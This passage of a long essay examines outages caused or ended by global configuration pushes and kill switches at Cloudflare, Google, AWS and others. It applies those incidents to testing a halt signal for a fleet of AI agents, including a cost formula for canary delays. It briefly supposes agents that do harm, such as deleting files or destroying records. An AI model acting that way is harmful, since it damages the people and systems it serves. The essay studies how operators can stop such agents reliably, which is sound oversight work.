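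Readers on Hacker News disagreed about whether this was practical. One thought that a file which had to go out every few minutes left no time for a canary. Another replied that a few minutes was ample, because the file failed as soon as a proxy tried to load it. The second reader seems right about this fault. A file can change often without each version having to reach everyone at once, and one FL2 server could have rejected the bad version in seconds. The old proxy loaded the file but produced wrong scores, so Cloudflare would also have needed to run some known requests through it and check the results, which could probably be done within five minutes too.

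A halt signal can depend on other layers in the same way. Suppose an operator wants to stop the 50 agents on one team in a fleet of 5,000, and each agent checks a list of team members to decide whether the order applies to it. The operator tests the halt on two agents, and both stop correctly. If another system then rebuilds the list with an error and sends it to the whole fleet, the same halt might stop all 5,000 agents or none. The operator's test would not have caught the error because it used the old list.

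## What happens when an off switch is used on a whole network?

Cloudflare ended its July 2019 outage by switching off one component worldwide, and caused its December 5, 2025 outage in much the same way. Google and Amazon also used off switches to end large outages in 2025. The signal usually traveled quickly, but working out what to switch off, getting access to the switch and restarting afterwards often took much longer.

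### Seven minutes to switch off a firewall

The "global terminate" switch that Cloudflare used in 2019 disables a single component on every server. After a faulty firewall rule went out, engineers needed 18 minutes to determine that the firewall, not an attack, was the cause. Somebody proposed the global terminate at 14:02 UTC, a team member executed it at 14:07, and traffic and processor use were back to normal worldwide by 14:09.

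Staff spent most of those seven minutes logging in. Graham-Cumming explains that they reached their internal control panel through Access, Cloudflare's own login service, which the outage had taken down. They had to use a bypass they had rarely practiced. Once in, they found that some colleagues had lost access because a security feature disables the accounts of people who seldom use the control panel. That rule is sensible for most tools, but it can lock out people who need a tool only in emergencies.

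The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so customers went 45 minutes without its rules, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working. This was a small loss of protection in exchange for ending an outage that had been blocking most traffic.

Engineers spent the 45 minutes testing. They moved paying customers' traffic out of one city and used some of the remaining traffic there to check that this rule had caused the trouble and that removing it worked. They then turned the firewall back on worldwide. Cloudflare had stopped the firewall everywhere at once but tested the restart in one city first, which makes sense because a delay did far more harm before the stop than after it.

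### No quick switch in November 2025

In November 2025 Cloudflare apparently had no equally quick way to turn off its bot management system. By 13:37 UTC engineers were confident that the system's data file had triggered the outage, but they didn't stop the system from making and sending new files until 14:24. Because servers already held a bad file, engineers also had to put an old, good version into the distribution queue and force the core proxy to restart. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing.

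Prince later promised more global kill switches for features. A switch for bot management might have let the proxy skip the faulty file soon after 13:37, which would have cut most of an hour from the outage. Customers would have lost their bot scores, but those scores were already missing or wrong.

However, a kill switch would have helped little during the first 129 minutes, because engineers did not yet know which component to turn off. They spent much of that time trying to repair Workers KV, the data store, which was failing only because the proxy in front of it had failed. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by moving Workers KV and Access to an older version of the proxy, though they still had not found the cause.

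### How a kill switch caused the December 2025 outage

On December 5, Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers against the React flaw. The firewall holds a request's contents in memory to inspect them, and its limit had been 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a widely used framework for React websites, accepts up to 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began using its gradual deployment system to raise the firewall's limit to match.

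During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the staff turned it off with a kill switch that Cloudflare had built for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The order went out through the fast channel at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. It stopped the testing tool as intended, but also made many customers' websites return errors.

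Each rule in this system has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as blocking or logging them. The action "execute" runs a second set of rules. Cloudflare used an execute rule to run test rules on live traffic before releasing them to customers. When Cloudflare applied the kill switch to the execute rule, servers correctly skipped it, and the test rules stopped running.

The error came one step later, when the program gathered the results. If a rule's action was "execute", the code for this step, written in the programming language Lua, read a number from an object in the rule's record to find the second set's results. That object existed only if the second set had run. The kill switch had stopped the rule but left its action as "execute", so the code still tried to read the number. Because the object did not exist, Lua raised an error and the visitor got an error page. Checking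 first that the object existed would have prevented this.

According to Cloudflare, staff followed a written procedure and had used the same kill switch a number of times before to limit incidents. They had never used it on an execute rule, so nobody noticed the mistake in the code for many years. CrowdStrike had similarly gained false confidence from its earlier rules.

The outage affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and nearly every request to their sites failed. The new proxy processed the same command without errors, so a canary would have caught the fault only if it included a server running the old proxy and handling one of these sites.

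Cloudflare was rolling out that morning's urgent change, a larger memory limit, in stages, but it sent a second change, the shutdown of a tool nobody needed, everywhere at once. In its later review, Cloudflare described the shutdown, too, as part of getting ahead of attackers. That is true of the project as a whole, but the first account gives no sign that leaving the tool on for another hour would have exposed any customer. The kill switch had no staged mode, so staff could disable the tool everywhere or not at all.

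Cloudflare was already reviewing the fast channel because of the November outage, and it believed its planned changes would have helped. Gergely estimates in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that staging all global configuration could take months, and Cloudflare had had 17 days since the November outage.

Undoing the order was simpler than undoing CrowdStrike's update. Cloudflare's servers still received configuration while returning errors, so the reversal reached all of them within a minute, by 09:12. Automated alerts had gone off at 08:50, so people took 21 minutes to find the cause and reverse it. Some of this delay came from the company's own security systems. Cloudflare reports that in both 2025 outages these systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

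### Google's red button

When Google released a new quota check in Service Control on May 29, 2025, it included what it called a "red button" to turn the check off. The check failed on June 12. Ventrata, a company whose web checkout suffered in the outage, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

According to the report, Google diagnosed the problem quickly but was slow to deploy the red button. The policy with the blank fields had spread worldwide within seconds. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. But the red button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout finished at around 40 minutes. Google does not explain why a red button built in advance needed 15 minutes of preparation. Diagnosis to full rollout took about half an hour.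 In 2019, Cloudflare recovered nine minutes after identifying the firewall, even though its staff had been locked out.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that the Google team's safety plan was to turn the new check off with the red button if it broke something. He suggests they may have expected the button to take effect sooner. This is his guess, but it fits the fact that Google had given the feature a red button and no feature flag, a setting that lets an operator turn a feature on for part of a fleet at a time. A flag might have kept the failure small, while the red button could only limit the damage afterward. Congdon concludes that kill switches are necessary but can't replace rolling out new code gradually.

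Google's report also states that a flag would have led staff to catch the problem in staging. Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer at Airbnb who writes the Surfing Complexity blog, questions this in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025). He asks how Google can know, given that the new code ran in production for two weeks without failing. His doubt seems justified, because the code crashed only on a certain kind of policy change. If Google had turned the flag on region by region between May 29 and June 11 and no such change had occurred, every region would have looked healthy, and the June 12 policy would still have crashed them all. The flag would have helped only if some regions still had the new code turned off on June 12, or if somebody had deliberately tested a policy with blank fields.

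### Restarting everything at once

The red button stopped the crashes but did not immediately restore service. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) collects Google's updates from the outage. These put the start at 10:49 Pacific time, so the red button had reached every region by about 11:30. Google reported all regions except us-central1 as recovered at 12:30, though its first summary gave 12:48. The incident as a whole ended at 13:49, but the last affected product, which runs customers' AI models, did not recover until 18:18.

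Us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, was slow to recover because its many copies of Service Control restarted together, all read the same database table, and overloaded the database. Programmers normally prevent this with randomized exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. A program using it waits before retrying a failed request, doubles the wait after each failure, and adds a random amount so that thousands of copies don't retry at the same moment. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some of the load to other databases.

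Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a worse case of the same problem four months later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a management system in its Northern Virginia region holds a lease on each physical server. A lease is a permission that expires unless renewed. A server without one could not accept new virtual machines, though those already on it kept running. Renewal depended on a database called DynamoDB, so when DynamoDB became unreachable late on October 19, the leases gradually ran out.

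DynamoDB came back at 2:25 the next morning, and the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Suppose such a system can handle 100 requests a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. A queue of 500 clears in five minutes. In a queue of 5,000, every request behind the first 1,000 expires before its turn, so the system spends its time on expired requests while new attempts join the queue. AWS, which calls this state "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB came back, every server had a lease again.

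Facebook avoided a sudden surge in load when it restored service after its global outage of October 4, 2021. Some of its data centers were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook (2021) says its staff learned to bring load back gradually through "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data center or a whole region offline. They had never practiced losing the whole network, but the smaller drills were similar enough to prepare them.

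An operator that halts a whole fleet should expect a similar surge when the fleet resumes. The operator can usually restart the fleet in stages, since a restart rarely has to be immediate, even when the halt may have to be. Testing only the halt would leave the restart untested.

### When the outage locks out the people who must end it

Facebook's outage began when an engineer's command, meant only to measure spare capacity, disconnected all the links between the company's data centers. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's smaller sites also had an automatic off switch. If a site's name servers, which tell browsers where to find Facebook, lost contact with the data centers, they stopped announcing themselves to the rest of the internet. This is reasonable when a single site breaks, because visitors can use another one. On October 4 every site lost contact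 and withdrew at the same time, leaving visitors no other site to use, although nobody had ordered a global stop.

The loss of the name servers also broke many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages. Their normal network connection to the data centers and the separate backup were both down, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings. Physical security slowed them down further, since the company had designed the equipment to be hard to alter even in person.

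Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, had a similar problem in July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The company's operations center had no backup connection through another provider, according to the news outlet BIV's coverage of the assessment, so staff had to travel to remote sites to reach the equipment while Rogers' own network was down.

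The outage at Google took down the company's status page, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so it failed too and they received no alert.

Graham-Cumming had listed the lockout among the causes of the 2019 outage, yet Cloudflare's staff were locked out again in both outages of 2025. The company had break-glass procedures, which give named people extra access in an emergency. But Cloudflare later admitted that only a few people could use them and that they gave access to few of the tools staff needed. It has since added new ways to get access.

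Giving more people emergency access to a network also creates more possible routes for attackers. Facebook decided that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That may be right for repairs in general, but the argument is weaker for a halt signal, because the operator may need to send one while the network is malfunctioning, and each minute of delay adds to the harm. A halt also requires much less access than a repair, since the sender only needs to be able to stop one system, not change how it works or read customers' data.

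### Do safety systems cause outages?

The December outage fits Hochstein's view that protective components become a common source of trouble once a system is fairly reliable. *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Hochstein, 2017) had made the stronger claim that most major incidents in such a system will involve either a protective component or a person's attempt to deal with a minor problem. It gave three examples from AWS. In one, from February 2017, an engineer was investigating a slow billing system. In another, from 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service.

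Cloudflare's kill switch matches both descriptions, because staff used it to deal with a minor problem and it existed to make the network more reliable. Hochstein is unsure whether Google's outage fits, because he can't tell whether the quota system was meant to protect the service or just to offer customers a feature.

The conjecture is plausible but imprecise. Hochstein does not define how reliable a system must be before it applies, so it is easy to dismiss counterexamples. The conjecture also concerns the share of major outages that involve safety systems, not how often safety systems do harm. If a company's safeguards absorb 99 of every 100 ordinary faults, they will be involved in many of the large outages that remain, even though the company would be far worse off without them.

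During the AWS disruption of October 2025, an automatic safety system did damage until engineers switched it off. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, regularly test those servers and stop using any that fail. That morning, new servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed the tests. The repeated changes overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic failover, which took even more working capacity out of use. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, the available healthy servers returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. Engineers left the failover off until 2:09 p.m., when new servers were starting normally again.

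Even so, Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, says he is "a huge fan" of kill switches as a reliability feature, because systems will always misbehave in unexpected ways and operators need to be able to change them while they run. He notes that kill switches had helped Cloudflare in earlier incidents. In *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, he told Stiefel that he thinks such devices are worth the added complexity, as seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes are in a car.

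The comparison with seat belts seems fair, but the evidence for seat belts is much better. Researchers can count the crashes in which a belt saved somebody and those in which it caused an injury. Cloudflare has published a detailed account of the one time its kill switch brought down a large part of the network, but no count of the incidents the switch cut short.

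## When is it worth delaying a stop to test it?

Testing a halt first is worthwhile if the test will, on average, prevent more damage than the fleet does while the operator waits. That comparison is easy for the CrowdStrike update and the three Cloudflare pushes, because waiting would have caused almost no harm. The purposes in the table come from the accounts by Graham-Cumming, CrowdStrike, Prince and Cloudflare. The other two columns are inferences from the same accounts.

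| Push | Purpose | Likely cost of waiting an hour | Would a canary have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Measure how a new firewall rule would perform, without blocking anything | Almost none | Almost certainly, if it handled live traffic and engineers watched processor use |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Collect data on possible new attack techniques | Data collection starts an hour later | Almost certainly, if it included Windows machines with sensor version 7.11 or later |
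| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Refresh the list of traits that distinguish bots from people | Slightly outdated bot scores | Yes on the new proxy, which crashed; on the old one only if somebody checked the scores |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Turn off an internal testing tool that nobody needed | Almost none | Yes, if it included the old proxy serving a site with managed firewall rules |

The case for speed is strongest for the November file. But Cloudflare rebuilt it only every five minutes, so its servers were already using a list up to five minutes old. A two-minute test of each new file would have raised that maximum to seven minutes.

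These four pushes are famous because they failed, so we can't conclude from them that fast channels are never necessary. Cloudflare's SharePoint rule of May 2019 used the same channel and was urgent. But none of the four had to reach every machine within seconds, and the companies risked a global push for routine work. Stopping agents that are doing damage is a harder case, because they can do more damage during every minute of testing.

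### The longest delay worth accepting

Suppose a fleet does harm worth H dollars a minute until it stops. The operator can send the halt to everyone now, or try it on a few agents for T minutes first. Waiting costs H × T. In return, the canary may expose a faulty halt before it reaches the rest of the fleet. Let q be the chance that the halt is faulty, d the chance that the canary reveals the fault if there is one, and D the damage a faulty halt would do if it reached everything. On average the test prevents damage worth q × d × D. Setting the two amounts equal gives the longest worthwhile delay:

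T = q × d × D / H

In an invented example where q is 1%, d is 80% and D is $50 million, the test is worth $400,000. If the agents do $100,000 of harm a minute, waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than four minutes. If they do $10,000 of harm a minute, the limit is 40 minutes.

An operator who waits four minutes breaks even on average. If the canary would reveal nothing more after the first minute, sending the halt then leaves an average gain of $300,000.

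The formula ignores what happens after the canary exposes a fault. Somebody then has to repair the halt, and the agents go on doing harm for another R minutes. If the operator had sent the faulty halt to everyone, it would have done D in damage but at least stopped the agents. Catching the fault therefore saves D − H × R instead of D, and the formula becomes:

T = q × d × (D/H − R)

If a repair takes 30 minutes, the longest worthwhile test delay falls from four minutes to about 3.8. The change is small because the canary catches a fault only once in 125 halts. Repair time matters much more when the agents do harm quickly. If they do more than about $1.7 million of harm a minute, letting them run for another 30 minutes costs more than the $50 million in damage from a faulty halt. No test is worthwhile at that rate, because the operator should send the halt even if it knows the halt is faulty.

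False alarms also use up some of the time. When a canary wrongly fails a sound halt, the agents keep running while people investigate. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company cut the false positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two engineers confirmed the lower rate by reviewing 500 failed checks, so it may be the share of failures that were wrong rather than the share of good changes that failed. If a sound halt failed its canary 12.1% of the time and each false alarm took 30 minutes to clear up, false alarms would add an average of 3.6 minutes of harm, almost the entire 3.8-minute allowance. At 2.7%, they would add 0.8 minutes and leave about three for the test.

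### If the faulty halt doesn't stop the agents

The most important assumption is that a faulty halt still stops the agents. If it does the damage but leaves them running, the operator has to repair the halt with or without a canary. The repair time then cancels out, and the longest worthwhile delay goes back to four minutes.

A halt could also break the channel the operator needs for the repair, as CrowdStrike's file did on many machines. Suppose repairing a global failure takes five hours, while repairing a halt that only the canary received takes 30 minutes. Catching the fault early then prevents both the damage and four and a half hours of further harm, so a delay of about 6.2 minutes is worthwhile. If the faulty halt does nothing, a canary has no damage to prevent, and the operator would learn of the failure just as quickly by sending the halt to everyone.

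The formula also works only if harm accumulates steadily. If harm starts at $100,000 a minute but doubles every two minutes, perhaps because the agents are spreading to new systems, the same $400,000 covers only 2.5 minutes of testing. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $500,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $50 million has reason to test for longer than the formula allows. If the agents might kill somebody, a price per minute is probably the wrong way to decide, and the case for stopping at once is much stronger.

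### How quickly a canary can raise an alarm

In each of Cloudflare's three outages, the first automatic alarm came about three minutes after the trouble began, counting the November 2025 outage from the first errors on customer traffic. If that is roughly how long an alarm takes, a four-minute allowance would leave an operator about a minute to read it and decide what to do.

Those alarms were reacting to failures across much of a global network, and a canary produces a much weaker signal. In Google's example, a faulty 5% canary produces an overall error rate of 1%, which Google says can be hard to tell apart from ordinary errors. Its solution is to measure the canary separately from the rest of the service. Alarms could also take less than three minutes, since Graham-Cumming lists the slow alert for the drop in global traffic among the causes of the 2019 outage.

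Netflix has detected some faults within seconds. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain why its earlier tests were slow. An ordinary statistical test keeps to its intended false alarm rate only if the engineer checks the result once, after collecting a fixed amount of data. Netflix's developers kept checking early, and each extra check made them more likely to mistake random variation for a fault. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often somebody checks.

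With that limit at 1%, the sequential test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. It took about 65 seconds to detect a fault that lengthened the typical delay before a video started by at most a quarter of a second. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more for either fault. Netflix could detect them this quickly because a huge number of people press play every second. The test took longer for devices that few customers own.

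Most engineering guidance recommends tests much longer than the four-minute allowance. Davidovič and Beyer's *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) reports that Google's automatic system for judging canaries needed at least five minutes of data, and that the analysis could take a few minutes more. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to Spinnaker, the release tool that Netflix and Google built, recommends at least 50 data points per measurement and suggests starting with a three-hour test. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* calls for soak times of hours and days rather than minutes. Updates to one of Microsoft's cloud products wait at least 24 hours between phases, according to *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances*.

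AWS (2021) gives the most detail, in comments to the US standards agency NIST. A typical release waits an hour after reaching its first machine or small share of traffic, waits another 12 hours after reaching the first group of regions, and takes four or five business days to reach the whole world. These waits are consistent with the formula. Delaying a routine feature does customers little harm, so H is close to zero and even a small chance of a serious fault justifies days of testing.

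For urgent changes, such as security fixes, AWS keeps every stage but shortens the waits. Its most senior engineers have to review the change, and people watch the rollout instead of leaving it to automation. Microsoft advises companies to decide in advance who may approve a faster rollout and on what criteria. If an emergency leaves no time to run the usual checks first, it advises running them during the rollout. Neither company gives a minimum acceptable wait.

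AWS's release system also blocks new changes while a serious alarm is active, because a change might make the problem worse. That is sensible for features, but it could also block a halt, which operators will usually send during an alarm. AWS lets developers override the block when a change is needed for recovery, and a halt would need the same exception.

### How many canaries, and which ones

A canary test can reveal a fault only if it includes at least one affected machine. If a fault affects a share p of a large fleet, the chance that n randomly chosen machines all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The December 2025 fault affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. If a similar fault hit 28% of machines, a test on ten random machines would have a better than 95% chance of including an affected one.

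If a fault affects 1% of machines, it takes 299 randomly chosen canaries to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. In a fleet of 5,000 agents, a random canary group of 50 would include an affected agent only about 40% of the time. Waiting longer would not help if none of the 50 had the configuration that triggers the fault.

Choosing canaries deliberately is therefore much more efficient than choosing them at random. In December 2025, a single well-chosen server would have been enough. An operator with 20 known combinations of software version and task could test the halt on two or three agents of each kind, which takes 40 to 60 canaries instead of hundreds. AWS similarly releases a change first in a region with few requests, to limit the damage, and then in a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

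This works only if the operator knows which differences matter. Before the outage, Cloudflare's staff had no particular reason to think that a rule's "execute" action would matter to the kill switch. Some randomly chosen canaries are still useful for finding combinations nobody thought of.

The figures of 10 and 299 also hold only if one affected canary is enough to reveal the fault, which is reasonable for a crash. Subtler effects need far more data. Under the formula Lindon and colleagues give for a single look at the data, an engineer needs about 3,500 observations from the canary and as many from a comparison group to rule out, with 95% confidence, a difference of more than ten percentage points anywhere in a measurement's distribution. Halving that margin takes four times as many observations. A busy web server collects 3,500 observations quickly, but an agent stops only once per halt,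 so 50 canaries give only 50 observations of stopping.

Larger canaries also put more of the fleet at risk. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a method for choosing the size of each stage in a release. The company first sets a budget for the total damage it will accept and a maximum probability of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the change's effect and makes the next stage as large as those limits allow. A crude version for halts divides the budget by the damage per agent. If a faulty halt would do $50 million of damage across 5,000 agents, or $10,000 each, a budget of $500,000 allows a canary of 50 agents, even if all of them fail.

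This is close to the problem of testing a halt, but Li and colleagues don't account for the harm caused by each minute of delay, so their method can't determine when to skip the test altogether. It also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on who else received the change, which would often be false for agents that share a database or pass work to each other.

### Faults that a canary misses

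Some faults appear only when the whole fleet acts at once. Fifty agents saving their work to a shared database as they stop may cause no trouble, but 5,000 doing so at once could overload it. Many copies restarting together overloaded Google's us-central1 region in June 2025, and restarting a few would not have revealed the problem.

Sharing a database can also hide a fault that the canary does trigger. Google warns that a faulty canary may slow down the systems it shares with the rest of the service, so both groups perform worse and the comparison between them looks normal. For example, an agent that stops while holding a lock on a database record could block every other agent that needs that record. Google therefore recommends setting fixed limits on errors as well as comparing the groups.

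Other faults take too long to appear. KL and colleagues distinguish loud faults, such as crashes, from "slow burns" that become visible only after hours of traffic. They add that the smallest canaries often provide too little data for some checks, and that Meta's engineers can choose to skip those checks at that stage. A quick test of a halt mainly catches loud faults. It could show that agents crash the machines they run on, but probably not that they left a few customer records half finished.

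A canary may also pass because it did nothing during the test. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a canary system for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. One of its software tests confirms that the system promotes a new version even if that version handled no traffic during its soak time. AWS avoids this by requiring a minimum amount of activity as well as a soak time, such as 100 requests of a given type. The equivalent for a halt is to test it on agents in the middle of varied work, because stopping an idle agent reveals little.

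All this makes the 80% in the example uncertain. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Since many incidents don't begin with a release, canaries must catch more than a quarter of faulty releases. If releases caused half of Waze's incidents, canaries would catch 50% of the faulty ones. But a halt's canary may run for only minutes, so it could easily catch a smaller share.

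People also have to act on the result. Davidovič and Beyer say that users at Google sometimes ignored a failed canary and released a broken version, often because they didn't trust the automation. An operator watching agents delete files will be even more tempted to dismiss a failed test as a false alarm.

### Why the numbers are hardest to get in an emergency

An operator can estimate some of these quantities before an emergency. The damage from a faulty halt depends mostly on what the agents do and which systems rely on them, both of which the operator can study. It can also measure how often a canary catches faults by sending deliberately broken halts to test agents. The harm per minute and the chance that the halt is faulty are much harder to know beforehand.

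The harm per minute depends on the emergency. At first the operator may know that dozens of agents are misbehaving, but not how many others are or what they have reached. In both 2019 and November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack when the cause was their own change. The agents also go on doing harm while the operator investigates. If the operator spends five minutes deciding whether a four-minute test is worthwhile, the harm done in that time can outweigh the benefit of the test.

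Past releases are a poor guide to the chance of a faulty halt. Cloudflare's 2019 outage was its first global one in six years. If Cloudflare changed its firewall rules throughout those years as often as it did just before the outage, it made about 17,000 changes, one of which caused a global outage. At that failure rate, the delay worth accepting in the example would fall from four minutes to less than two seconds. But engineers released those rules every day, while a fleet-wide halt might happen once a year and use code that has hardly ever run.

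Practice halts help, but it takes many of them to show that a fault is unlikely. After 20 drills without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is at most 1% would take 299 fault-free drills. Even those would not cover every condition, because an engineer may write the real halt in a hurry and send it over a network that is already failing.

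The uncertainty can make the formula almost useless for choosing an exact delay. If the chance of a fault is between 0.1% and 5%, and the harm is between $20,000 and $500,000 a minute, the longest worthwhile delay in the example ranges from five seconds to 100 minutes. The formula is more useful for extreme cases. An operator should test the shutdown of a tool that nobody is using, but should not spend ten minutes testing a halt for agents that are destroying a hospital's records.

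For the cases in between, it is better to set the rules before an emergency. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for the related problem of agents that propose changes to themselves. The operator sorts possible changes into risk tiers in advance. The tier determines how large the canary is, how long it runs, and who may approve or reverse the change. The operator also sets the passing criteria before the test begins. For halts, the tiers would need to reflect the harm of waiting as well as the risk of the change, so a more dangerous emergency would call for a shorter test.

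## How have Cloudflare and CrowdStrike changed their fast channels?

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike now use staged releases for the kinds of change that caused their outages. Neither company has explained, in describing its new process, how it would send a change too urgent to stage.

### Cloudflare's promise of 2019

After the July 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming published a list of seven repairs. Engineers had already restored the missing limit on processor use and checked all 3,868 firewall rules for similar mistakes. Another repair was to release firewall rules in stages, as Cloudflare did with its other software, while keeping "the ability to do emergency global deployment for active attacks".

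He did not define an active attack or say who could declare one. When Cloudflare rushed out its SharePoint rule in May 2019, the flaw was already public, but the large spike in attempts to exploit it seems to have come slightly later. A strict definition might therefore have delayed the very rule he used to justify the fast channel. But if any newly published flaw counted as an emergency, the firewall team could go back to sending much of its work everywhere at once.

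It is unclear how well Cloudflare kept this promise. By December 2025 it was running new firewall rules on live traffic before releasing them to customers. That sounds more like its 2019 simulate mode than a canary, because Cloudflare does not say that only part of the network ran the rules. Later that month Cloudflare wrote that it had not applied its staged method to configuration changes, which would normally include firewall rules. The promise also covered only firewall rules, not the data files and control flags behind the 2025 outages.

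### Code Orange and Snapstone

After the outage of December 5, 2025, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. Two weeks later it announced a project called "Code Orange: Fail Small". A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, and Cloudflare had declared only one before. The company planned to roll out every configuration change in stages, make its programs handle errors better, and give staff faster access during an outage.

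The company aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, and Cloudflare announced on May 1 that it had done so.

Cloudflare's main change was to apply its staged software release process, "health-mediated deployment", to configuration. Each team sets its own success measures, stages and rollback plan. Some services need a longer wait before a change moves to more data centers, while others stop the rollout at a lower error rate and accept more false alarms.

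Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package that the company can release, monitor and reverse like a new version of a program. Teams could already handle configuration this way, but it took a lot of work and they did it inconsistently. A team decides what goes into a package, which can be a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a control flag like the one involved in the December outage.

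Cloudflare says that if the November change went out today, the system would detect the failure while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for the new proxy, which crashed on the file, but detecting the failure on the old proxy would require a check on the file's size or on the bot scores. Cloudflare doesn't say how long each stage lasts or whether it still rebuilds the file every five minutes. If it does, and a release takes longer than that, new versions will start going out before earlier ones have finished.

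Snapstone might not have caught the December fault until the change reached paying customers on the old proxy. Cloudflare normally starts a rollout with employees and free customers, and free customers had been the first to move to the new proxy, which handled the kill switch without errors. Staging would still have limited the damage, but less than if Cloudflare had included both proxies from the start.

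Cloudflare still releases software frequently with staged rollouts. In one week of April 2026, it started more than 50 releases of the Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs on its network. These releases go out in waves, and a new one often starts before the last has finished. This keeps development fast but probably makes faults harder to trace, because several recent changes may be spreading at once.

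### Containing faults and getting staff back in

Cloudflare also divided some systems into separate copies that serve different groups of customers. One copy of the Workers runtime serves only free customers and receives changes first. The least critical copies get updates quickly and often, and the most critical ones get them more slowly. If a change breaks the first copy, the others keep running the old version.

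The company also reviewed what happens when one component fails inside another, and its programs now fail stale where they can. After the December outage, it said some services would probably let customers choose whether they fail open or closed.

Cloudflare created backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important services during an outage, addressing the lockouts of 2019 and 2025. It tested them in small teams, then held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. Cloudflare has not listed the 18 services or reported how the drill went, so outsiders can't tell whether staff could now send a kill switch faster.

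Cloudflare's engineers must also follow new coding rules, which AI reviewers check. One rule bans the `unwrap` method outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says enforcing the rules earlier would have stopped both 2025 outages at code review. That may be true, but Cloudflare wrote them after learning what had gone wrong.

### An outage caused by the repairs

Part of Code Orange caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that their traffic reaches Cloudflare. When a customer wanted to remove a block, staff had to do it by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky, so engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete blocks awaiting removal.

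Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task's database query included a filter for these blocks but left its value empty. The server ignored the filter and returned every customer's block, and the task began deleting them all. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what happened when the task ran by itself.

Changes to the address database took effect across the network immediately because Cloudflare had not finished building staged releases for it. Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC, the task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer blocks, or about a quarter. Because it worked through the blocks gradually, an engineer was able to stop it before it withdrew the rest, which would have taken about two and a half more hours at that rate.

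The gradual deletion limited the damage much as a staged rollout would have, but no health check stopped it automatically. Staff began responding to failures after 17 minutes and took another 33 to find and stop the task. It would have been safer to finish staging the database before automating the deletions.

Immediate changes also helped with the repair. Many customers restored their own service by announcing their addresses again in Cloudflare's control panel. About 300 address blocks needed more work because the task had also deleted settings from Cloudflare's servers. Engineers had to send an update to every machine, and finished at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline is an hour shorter.

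Cloudflare plans to release copies of the address database in stages, so it can quickly return to one that worked. It also plans an automatic breaker that stops changes if they happen too fast or affect too much. The breaker would have helped in February, but a global halt is also fast and broad, so an operator using one would need a way to let a genuine halt through.

### What "in most cases" leaves out

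In December 2025 Cloudflare said it would roll out "any configuration change" in stages. When it announced that this work was finished, it wrote that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. In the same post it said, without mentioning exceptions, that products handling customers' traffic no longer receive configuration changes instantly. Both statements could be true if all the exceptions are in systems that don't handle that traffic, but Cloudflare does not say so.

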